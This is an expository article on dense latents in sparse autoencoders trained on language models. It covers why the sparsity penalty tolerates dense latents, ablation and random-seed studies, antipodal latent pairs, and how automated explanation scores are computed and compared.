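# Dense sparse-autoencoder latents and the low scores of their automatic explanations

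## Sparse autoencoders, dense latents and machine-written explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger one from a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers train SAEs on language models because most of the models' own neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to interpret. The units of an SAE, called latents, more often respond to one recognisable kind. An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to explain by hand, so a second language model usually writes a short explanation of each one. A test then measures how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active.

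Most latents fire on well under 1 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in ordinary text. A few, called dense latents, fire on 10 percent or more, and their explanations tend to score poorly. Researchers have not yet settled how much of this is due to the latents themselves and how much to the way the explanations are written and tested.

### From an activation to a handful of latents

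A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token in its input. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A residual-stream activation is the value of that vector for one token after one layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that several of the studies below use, each activation is a list of 768 numbers.

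Single entries of the list rarely mean much. The hypothesis behind SAEs is that meaning sits in directions: the model represents a concept by adding a multiple of some fixed vector to the activation, and there are many more such vectors than the space has dimensions. An SAE tries to recover them by writing each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of length $n$, an SAE with $M$ latents ($M$ much larger than $n$) computes

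$$\pi_i = \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i, \qquad \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M)$$

and rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Latent $i$ has an encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The dot product of $\mathbf{e}_i$ with $\mathbf{x}$, plus a bias $b_i$, gives the pre-activation $\pi_i$, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of the $M$ pre-activations to zero. A latent fires on a token if its value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the decoder directions of the latents that fired, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$.

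Two choices of $\sigma$ matter for dense latents. TopK, used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU, studied in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), keeps a pre-activation if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, learned separately for each latent, and otherwise sets it to zero. Much of the evidence on dense latents comes from the public JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of its Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (*Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024).

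Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ small. A TopK SAE needs no further push towards sparsity, because $k$ already caps the number of active latents. A JumpReLU SAE does need one, and its loss charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every latent that fires:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

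where $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$.

### Density, and why the sparsity penalty tolerates dense latents

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it fires. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as dense if its density is above 0.1. This cut-off is a convention. Gao and colleagues found that the log densities of all the latents in their SAEs were roughly Gaussian, with no second peak to suggest a separate population of dense latents.

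Write $p_i$ for the density of latent $i$. The average number of latents active on a token, known as L0, is then

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{f_i(\mathbf{x})>0\}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

so the densities of all the latents add up to L0. This holds whether or not the latents tend to fire together.

Take an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60. The mean density is 60/16,384, or about 0.37%. It helps to think of L0 as a budget of 60 places per token. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens is some 82 times as dense as the average latent, and yet it uses only 0.3 of the 60 places. Twenty such latents use 6 places and leave 54 for everything else. Very different SAEs can therefore arrive at the same L0:

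| Arrangement of 16,384 latents | Places filled by dense latents | Density of each remaining latent | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents equally dense | 0 | 0.37% | 60 |
| 20 latents at 30% | 6 | 0.33% | 60 |
| 60 latents at 100% | 60 | 0% | 60 |

The average sparsity penalty is $60\lambda$ in every row. In research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the general point that the L0 penalty, averaged over a batch of tokens, equals $\lambda M \bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is the mean density. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on how the densities are spread around that mean. They add that much the same is true of TopK, where $k$ fixes the sum of the densities but not their distribution.

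A dense latent is not free, of course. At 30% it costs $0.3\lambda$ per token on average, against $0.0037\lambda$ for the average latent. What the penalty lacks is any surcharge for firing often: the thousandth firing costs $\lambda$, exactly as the first did. The same thing shows up in the gradient that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive for the JumpReLU threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\;\big|\;\pi_i=\theta_i\,\big]-\lambda\Big)\,q_i(\theta_i)$$

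Here $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction, and $q_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the pre-activation lands right at the threshold. The expectation is the amount by which the latent's weakest firings reduce reconstruction error. The threshold settles where this reduction equals $\lambda$, regardless of the latent's density. If activations vary substantially along some direction on nearly every token, a latent for that direction can reduce the error by at least $\lambda$ on a large share of tokens, and the loss does not then push it to fire less often.

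Training can drift towards the case in the last row of the table. An SAE can always represent every token with the same $k$ directions, the ones that explain the most variance, much as principal component analysis does. Gao and colleagues checked for such solutions in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, by averaging the density of the 768 densest latents. Solutions with many dense latents began to appear around $k=256$ and were clear at $k=512$, where the latents also became noticeably harder to interpret.

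At the sparsity levels researchers normally use, dense latents make up a very small part of the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents (fewer than 79) fired on more than 10% of tokens. The share fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs. Dense latents account for a much larger share of firings. In the middle row of the table, the 20 dense latents are only 0.12% of the dictionary but produce 10% of all firings. A random sample of latents will therefore almost never include a dense one, even though about six are active on a random token.

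Gated SAEs, whose sparsity penalty depends on the size of the activations, have fewer latents above 10% density than TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, though at a 1% cut-off they can have more than JumpReLU SAEs. They also reconstruct the activations less faithfully at a given L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think it plausible that avoiding very frequent latents makes reconstruction worse. Later training methods penalize frequent latents directly, with penalties that grow faster than density. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use such a penalty for the Gemma 3 SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*.

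### How a machine explains a latent

The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million latents, too many to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline to label latents automatically (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024).

They ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then chose 40 windows of 32 tokens in which it was active. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received these windows with the active tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed after the text, and wrote a short description of what the examples had in common. For instance, one latent fired in "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its explanation mentioned prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return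 or a reversal. A scorer, also a language model, then used the explanation to judge where the latent fires in other windows. The tests differ in whether the scorer judges whole windows or single tokens, and in whether it also has to predict activation strength.

The choice of examples affects the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the strongest activations, it tended to write specific explanations that fitted those examples but missed the rest of what the latent did. Examples drawn evenly from every tenth of the activation range sometimes led to explanations too broad to be useful. So the score applies to one sentence that one explainer wrote from 40 windows. A latent with a density of 30% fires about 3 million times in 10 million tokens, but 40 windows of 32 tokens contain only 1,280 tokens.

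The design also assumes sparsity. Paulo and colleagues treat a good explanation as a binary classifier that separates text where the latent fires from text where it does not. They justify this by noting that latents rarely fire, and if a latent is almost always at zero, knowing when it is nonzero is most of what there is to know about it. This argument is sound for the typical latent but weaker for one that is active on every third token.

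### What a low score can mean

A low score can mean that the latent follows no rule that anyone could put into words. Paulo and colleagues expect this of some latents, and they consider the pipeline to be working properly when it gives those latents low scores. A low score can also mean that a rule exists but the pipeline failed to find it, or found it but could not test it.

Their own paper supplies cases of the second sort. They say that they expect latents active over longer stretches of text to come out badly, because the explainer sees only 32 tokens at a time, and they leave such latents to future work. They also describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that pushes the model towards words about reputation. In terms of its effect on the output, that is a one-line explanation. In terms of the text that sets it off there is no simple description, and its score on one of the standard tests is only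 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. (The output-side explanation needs a different kind of test, one that changes the latent's value and looks at what the model then writes.)

Researchers have differed on whether dense latents are meaningful. Smith and colleagues set out to remove them, then conceded that they may be meaningful directions that nobody has managed to interpret, or a mixture of legitimate and pathological latents. Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect real features of the model, but they report explaining fewer than half of them.

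Part of the difficulty is that "this latent means something" can mean any of three things. The first is that the model stores some piece of information along the latent's direction, or uses that direction in later computation. The second is that some procedure can predict on which tokens the latent will be active. The third is that a short sentence tells a reader enough to make that prediction. The third claim implies the second, but otherwise one can easily be true while another is false.

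A latent can fire erratically even when its direction is meaningful. Suppose that activations move steadily along some direction as a passage goes on, so that the direction records position. The latent fires only where the projection exceeds its threshold. When a token's projection is close to the threshold, small disturbances from the rest of the activation determine whether the latent fires, so the firing pattern looks erratic even though position changes smoothly. When Sun and colleagues looked for latents that track position, they therefore measured the projection onto the decoder direction and ignored the threshold, because the direction may carry the information whether or not the latent fires.

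A modest explanation score is weak evidence that a direction matters to the model, because even arbitrary directions are somewhat predictable. As a baseline, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar explain-and-predict test on an SAE with random weights, whose latents are arbitrary directions not fitted to the model by training. These latents scored markedly worse than those of trained SAEs, but their average score was clearly above zero.

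Very high density can even make a latent easy to explain. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 latents and $k=512$, giving a mean density of 25%, and found that explanations built from simple token patterns scored well because many of the latents fired on almost every token. "Fires on nearly every token" is a short, accurate explanation, but it gives almost no information about what the latent represents. Gao and colleagues treat this as a flaw in any measure based only on whether a latent is active.

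Even the claim about direction needs care when several dense latents are active at once. If the model represents two quantities on two axes, and both are present on most tokens, an SAE can reconstruct the plane from any two directions that span it, including two that each mix the quantities. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility. With such mixed latents, the plane would be meaningful, but neither latent would have a simple explanation.

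An automatic score is most directly relevant to the claim about language, but it evaluates only the one sentence that the explainer produced. To learn whether a dense direction comes from the model or from the SAE, researchers have to work with the activations themselves, for example by removing the direction and training a new SAE on what remains.

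## Whether dense latents are artefacts of training

Dense latents could originate in the SAE or in the language model. On the by-product view, they are a side effect of SAE training. The sparsity penalty adds nothing extra for frequent firing, so training may produce a few latents that are active on nearly every token and reduce the error left by the sparse latents. On the signal view, the language model itself stores some information on most tokens, such as position in the text, and an SAE needs frequently active latents to reconstruct it.

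*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a penalty meant to remove dense latents. In the comments, a reader defended something like the signal view, arguing that these latents might be basis directions for a subspace that really is dense. If so, the reader argued, splitting them up could make the SAE less faithful to the model even while interpretability scores improved. Smith and colleagues replied that this was plausible, and that they would probably have checked the method further if they had been continuing to work on SAEs.

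Removing the directions that dense latents use from the model's activations, then retraining the SAE, can help show whether these latents are a by-product of training or reconstruct a signal in the model. New dense latents should appear along other directions if they are a by-product, because the loss and architecture have not changed, but few should appear if they reconstruct a signal, because that signal is gone.

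### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues ran this experiment at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text, found the dense latents, and set the component of every activation in the span of those latents to zero. If the columns of a matrix $D$ are the latents' directions, and $D^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse, the new SAE receives

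$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - DD^{+}\mathbf{x}$$

in place of $\mathbf{x}$. For comparison they trained another SAE after removing the span of an equal number of non-dense latents. They did all this at two dictionary sizes, 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original, and Sun and colleagues describe it as having virtually none. Removing the same number of sparse latents had no comparable effect.

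This is good evidence against the simplest explanation of dense latents as a by-product of training. A TopK SAE has $k$ places to fill on each token whatever the activations look like. If dense latents were only a convenient way to fill those places, they would have been just as useful in the new SAE, and plenty of directions were still available. For scale, figures that Sun and colleagues give for the smaller public Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer imply about 105 dense latents, which can span at most 105 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream.

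But the comparison matched the number of latents, not the amount of variance removed. Dense latents probably account for much more variance than sparse ones, so the experiment can't show whether the model stores a variable along a direction or its activations just vary a lot along it on most tokens. Suppose thousands of sparse features each have a small component along some direction $\mathbf{v}$. A few of them are active on any given token, so the projection onto $\mathbf{v}$ varies across all tokens, and an SAE may learn a dense latent for it. Deleting $\mathbf{v}$ would remove that latent too, although the model never used $\mathbf{v}$ as a variable. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy aggregates of this sort, and they call distinguishing them from true dense features an open problem.

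The share of dense latents is stable through the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two, so layer 25, where the ablation was run, is not typical. Neither of the two larger 2026 studies discussed below, one theoretical and one on random seeds, repeats the ablation on another layer or model.

Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. In every configuration the count levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps, so training for longer would not remove them. This is weaker evidence than the ablation, because a bias in the loss would act throughout training, which could also keep the count stable.

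Some of the dense-latent count does seem to be noise. In layers 0 to 4, the number of latents just above densities of 0.05 and 0.1 fluctuates from layer to layer, while the numbers above 0.2 and 0.3 do not. Sun and colleagues attribute this fluctuation to variability in SAE training. A latent with a density of 0.12 is therefore less reliable as an example of a dense signal than one with a density of 0.35.

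### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points almost exactly the other way. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent $i$, with encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the score is

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity. If some other latent is opposite to latent $i$ in both encoder and decoder, both cosines are $-1$ and the score is 1. A score of 0.9 requires cosines of about $-0.95$ each, or angles of about 162 degrees. Two identical latents would also score 1, since the product of two positive cosines is positive, but Sun and colleagues checked and found that scores near 1 came only from opposite pairs.

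The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those with a density above 0.3. The trend also appears in TopK SAEs on layer 11 of GPT-2 small and layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and in a JumpReLU SAE on layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B. Scores this high would be very unlikely by chance, because two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

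The pairs follow from a restriction in the SAE. A latent's value can't be negative, so a latent can push the reconstruction along its decoder direction but never back the other way. Suppose activations vary along one axis $\mathbf{v}$, with a coordinate $a$ that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. Two latents with decoder directions $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$ can rebuild it:

$$f_1 = \max(a,0),\qquad f_2=\max(-a,0),\qquad f_1\mathbf{v} + f_2(-\mathbf{v}) = a\,\mathbf{v}$$

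Only one of the two latents is ever active on a given token. Similarly, the 2025 workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most high-frequency latents have an opposite partner and that the two never fire together.

A single latent could in principle represent the whole axis if the SAE's constant vector moved to the bottom end, making every coordinate positive, but it would fire on more tokens than a pair. Suppose $a$ follows a standard normal distribution and the penalty per firing is $\lambda = 0.25$, so that firing lowers the loss only if it corrects an error larger than 0.5. A pair centred on zero then fires on 62% of tokens, about 31% for each latent, while a single latent measured from a constant at $-3$ fires on 99%. The pair fires less often because neither latent has to fire in the middle of the range, where tokens are most concentrated.

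Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, solved a closely related case exactly. His SAE penalises the sum of the latents' values instead of the number of firings, and the data lie on a single axis. With the constant at $b$, the penalty for a pair of latents is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}|a-b|$ (up to a fixed factor), which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $a$. If $a$ is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, so no values lie below it and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are tokens on both sides of the median and the SAE needs two. An optimal solution never needs more than two latents, even if the data include a cluster of unusually large values.

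This result implies that neither member of a pair should fire on more than half of all tokens when the penalty is small. Dorrell takes this to match Sun and colleagues' description of dense latents as firing on 10 to 50% of tokens. The match is loose, because Sun and colleagues also cite earlier reports of latents above 50%, and the SAEs they studied were trained with different sparsity rules.

The pair is an artefact in a sense, even if the axis is not, because a single latent that can take both signs could replace it. Dorrell, crediting Sun and colleagues, reports that the pairs disappear in SAEs with an AbsoluteTopK rule, which ranks latents by absolute value and keeps the sign. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates this on a small synthetic example with $k$ pairs of opposite features that never occur together. An ordinary SAE with $2k$ latents learned one direction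 for each feature, while an SAE with signed latents needed only $k$, one for each axis.

The synthetic data also show why a pair of opposite directions need not represent one signed quantity. A model with too few dimensions can put two unrelated features at opposite ends of the same axis if they rarely occur together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found five such pairs in a setting where the true features were known, and the SAEs learned a single latent per axis. One feature had a cosine of $-0.9997$ with its latent's decoder direction, so it lay on the negative side and the latent never fired for it. Opposite directions are therefore evidence that both ends of an axis are in use, but not that the ends are related in the way "early" and "late" are.

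Two opposite latents span only one dimension, so a set of dense latents spans fewer dimensions than an equal number of sparse latents, which have no such partners. The ablation therefore probably removed more dimensions from the comparison SAE's training activations than from those of the SAE trained without the dense subspace, yet the comparison SAE still learned dense latents. The number of deleted dimensions can't explain the result, though their variance still might.

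In a second 2025 workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo, Wu and Sachan found that dense latents align with the directions in which the residual stream varies most. On its own, this would fit the by-product view quite well, since the dictionary would be mostly sparse, with a few latents approximating principal component analysis. The later study by Sun and colleagues found that the alignment holds only partly. One antipodal pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents have little of their length in the space spanned by the first five.

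### One subspace, many possible sets of latents

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn much the same subspace for their frequent latents, but different individual latents. This result is important for anyone trying to explain these latents.

The subspace recurs, so it isn't an accident of initialisation. It could still be some other by-product of training, since principal component analysis also returns the same leading subspace each time, and nobody takes that as proof that each component has a meaning in the model. The individual latents don't recur, which is more informative and has a simple explanation based on what sparsity can and can't determine.

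If two independent variables each have their own axis and are each present on a share $p$ of tokens, latents aligned with those axes fire $2p$ times per token on average. (An antipodal pair of latents counts as one axis because only one member fires at a time.) If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees within the plane, they can still reconstruct every activation, but a token with at least one variable present now has a component along both new axes and needs two firings. The average becomes $2\,(1-(1-p)^2) = 4p-2p^2$.

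| Share of tokens on which each variable is present | Firings per token, latents aligned | Firings per token, latents turned by 45° | Extra firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.28 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 10% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

For rare variables, the wrong axes nearly double the number of firings, so training favours the right ones. The number of firings is the same on either set of axes when the variables are always present, so which axes the SAE learns can depend on the seed. The calculation ignores thresholds and assumes perfect reconstruction, so training a real SAE may favour some axes even in the last row.

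Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents could span the directions the model uses without individually aligning with any of them. They suspect this happens among the latents that track position, where one latent may combine distance from the start of a sentence with distance from the start of a paragraph.

A larger study of random seeds supports the mechanism but doesn't settle the question for dense latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in initialisation. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents still occupied much the same subspace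 from run to run.

To test whether a shared subspace could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 directions almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although every run recovered the plane itself. This is the same rotation problem, caused here by many features sharing few dimensions.

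In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents fired less often, with a mean density of 0.18% against 0.44% for the stable ones. So among latents in general, instability goes with low density and is not specific to dense latents. Gerasimov and colleagues do not report dense latents separately, and averages over thousands of latents are weak evidence about the few densest ones. The shared subspace in their study is also large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so agreement between runs is less striking than it would be for a subspace of a few dozen dimensions.

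In a control experiment with SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. The number of stable latents therefore depends on the activations as well as the training procedure.

Sun and colleagues looked for agreement across layers instead of seeds. Each layer of Gemma 2 2B has a separately trained SAE, and they measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by each layer's latents with density above 0.2. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. As a baseline, they compared 100 random non-dense latents from each layer and found angles near 90 degrees. I would expect such angles in any case, since two random samples of 100 from over 16,000 latents will rarely include matching ones.

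 The clusters themselves are harder to dismiss, because separately trained SAEs arrived at overlapping subspaces.

An SAE can recover a direction despite its high density. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five exactly, consistent with the 40% row of the table. With L0 set to 1.8 and one feature correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each included part of the correlated feature.

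In a larger version with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the SAE's L0 to 5. This damaged every latent, especially those for the most frequent features. The damaged latents still gave a lower loss than the correct ones, with a mean squared error of 2.73 for the trained SAE against 4.88 for an SAE given the correct directions and the same L0. For the layers they tested in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they estimate that a suitable L0 is around 200, and they note that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

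The experiments with synthetic features did not include a count of dense latents, so applying their results to the dense latents of Gemma Scope is an inference. If it holds, both views are partly right. The model contains signals that are present on most tokens, and the exact direction a latent takes within them depends partly on the researcher's choice of L0 and on the random seed.

An explainer describes one latent from one SAE. A second training run could cover the same dense subspace with different latents, which would fire on different tokens and need different explanations.

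## How simulation, detection and related tests score an explanation

A score of 0.6 is poor in one test of an explanation and excellent in another, because the tests give the scorer different tasks and different text.

One ordinary sparse latent, from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, can illustrate all of these tests. Paulo and colleagues published two explanations of it. The explainer wrote one from only the windows with the strongest activations, and it describes a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another. The other came from windows across the whole range of activations. It covers words for separation, such as "buffer", "zone" and "cushion", but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Apparently the latent fires most strongly on buffers and more weakly on words that only look similar.

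### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer reads the explanation and a passage and predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) then applied it to SAE latents.

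Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web-text dataset. They recorded the latent's activation on every token and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 received 5 of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, together with the value for each token, and wrote the explanation. GPT-3.5 then received the explanation and ten other fragments without the values. Five of these were again highly activating, and five were random fragments in which the latent's activation varied at least a little. Latents with fewer than 20 such fragments got no score. (Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for the simulation step too. Scoring needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public interface supplied those only for GPT-3.5.)

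There are no positive or negative windows here, because every token is a data point. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation over all 640 tokens in the ten fragments:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. An invented eight-token fragment shows how this works for the buffer latent:

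| | the | buffer | zone | between | the | two | armies | . | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Prediction A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Prediction B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

Prediction A misses the weaker activation on "zone", which lowers its correlation only slightly. Prediction B also wrongly treats "between" as a word about separation, and that one false positive lowers its correlation much more. Halving all the numbers in either row would leave its correlation unchanged, so the score depends on the pattern of the predictions but not their scale.

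Half of the fragments come from the top of the activation range because a random sample of 640 tokens would rarely include strong activations for any but the most common latents. The mixture also makes the test easier. When Cunningham and colleagues scored the same kind of explanations on random fragments alone, the scores fell considerably, although SAE latents still scored higher than the other directions they tried.

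*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the problem to how inputs are sampled rather than to the formula. It compares 18 metrics using two sanity checks, which test whether a metric detects missing or extra labels for a concept. Pearson correlation passes, but tests fail when they use only highly activating inputs or mix top-activating inputs with random ones.

An explanation with a high simulation score can still contain a good deal of error. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and takes this to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audits the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment. When used to predict where those neurons fire, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, so the neurons did not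 fire in more than a third of the predicted cases.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes many more tokens than detection or fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring one latent on 100 windows takes about 105,000 input tokens even in the more efficient of two versions of simulation, compared with 17,000 for detection and just under 20,000 for fuzzing. In detection and fuzzing, the scorer only has to answer yes or no.

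For detection, Paulo and colleagues drew 100 windows of 32 tokens in which the latent fires. They ranked the latent's activating windows by strength, split them into ten equal groups and took ten windows from each, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. They added 100 random windows in which it doesn't fire at all. The scorer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, received the explanation and five shuffled windows at a time, with nothing marked in the text, and answered 1 or 0 for each window. A window is a positive if the latent fires on at least one of its tokens. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the score is

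$$\text{detection score} = \frac{TP+TN}{200} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{100}+\frac{TN}{100}\right)$$

where $TP$ is the number of activating windows that the scorer recognises and $TN$ is the number of non-activating windows that it correctly rejects.

The wide explanation of the buffer latent has a detection score of 0.93, and the narrow one 0.74. If the narrow explanation caused no false alarms, the scorer recognised only 48 of the 100 activating windows. It would have missed most of the "buff" and "Buffy" windows. A test on only the strongest activations would include few of these windows.

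In fuzzing, the scorer sees windows with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. The marks are on the tokens where the latent fires in positive windows, and on tokens where it doesn't in negative ones. As before, the windows come five at a time and the score is the share of correct answers. The buffer latent scores 0.95 with the wide explanation and 0.80 with the narrow one.

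The marks make part of the task easier because the scorer doesn't have to find the active token, as it would in simulation. If "buffer" is marked, the scorer can compare that word with the explanation and ignore the rest of the sentence. Detection doesn't require finding the token either, but the scorer must decide whether anything in the window would activate the latent.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using random negatives. Most latents in their SAEs fire on less than 0.1% of tokens, so a random window without a firing is usually about something unrelated. For the buffer latent, such a window will almost never contain the word "buffer". The test therefore can't distinguish a latent that fires on the word everywhere from one that fires on it only in, say, chemistry. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing harder negatives from windows that activate similar latents.

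The even split between positives and negatives also matters when someone uses an explanation on ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires in 1% of windows, and a scorer with a detection score of 0.93 is right on 93% of positives and 93% of negatives. Out of 10,000 windows, it would flag 93 of the 100 that contain a firing and 693 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about one in eight flagged windows would contain a firing.

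Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that use no yes-or-no answers. Both are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen activating window ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. Surprisal scoring ranks each window $\mathbf{w}$ by how much the explanation $\mathbf{z}$ helps a language model to predict its text:

$$\log p(\mathbf{w}\mid \mathbf{z}) - \log p(\mathbf{w}\mid \mathbf{z}_0)$$

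where $\mathbf{z}_0$ is the filler explanation "Various unrelated sentences". Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the query and the windows into vectors, and the windows rank by their cosine similarity to the query. For the buffer latent, a window about a demilitarised zone should rank high on both measures, but one that mentions Buffy in passing might not, because neither score tells the model which word matters. (Another of their tests, intervention scoring, concerns the latent's effect on the model's output.)

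### The SAEBench version

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs on eight evaluations, one of which is a smaller test similar to detection. It samples 1,000 latents per SAE, excluding dead ones, which never fire, and records activations on 2 million tokens of text in contexts of 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini both writes and tests the explanations. To write one, it reads the sequences with the highest activations and others sampled with probability proportional to activation, with the active tokens marked.

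The test set for each latent has 14 unmarked sequences: 2 with the highest activations, 2 drawn with probability proportional to activation, and 10 drawn at random from the rest. The judge predicts which sequences activate the latent, and the score is the judge's accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues give no minimum activation for a positive sequence in their description of the test.

These numbers are not directly comparable with Paulo and colleagues' detection scores, because a judge that always answered "no" would score 0.50 in their test but 10/14, or 0.71, in this one. The 0.71 assumes that none of the random sequences activates the latent, so that 10 of the 14 correct answers are "no". That assumption is fair for the buffer latent but not for a dense one.

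The positives are also easier, because at least two of the four are the strongest activations in the sample and the other two are likely to be strong. The narrow explanation of the buffer latent, which missed about half the positives in detection, could match all four here. If it missed one, its score would still be 0.93.

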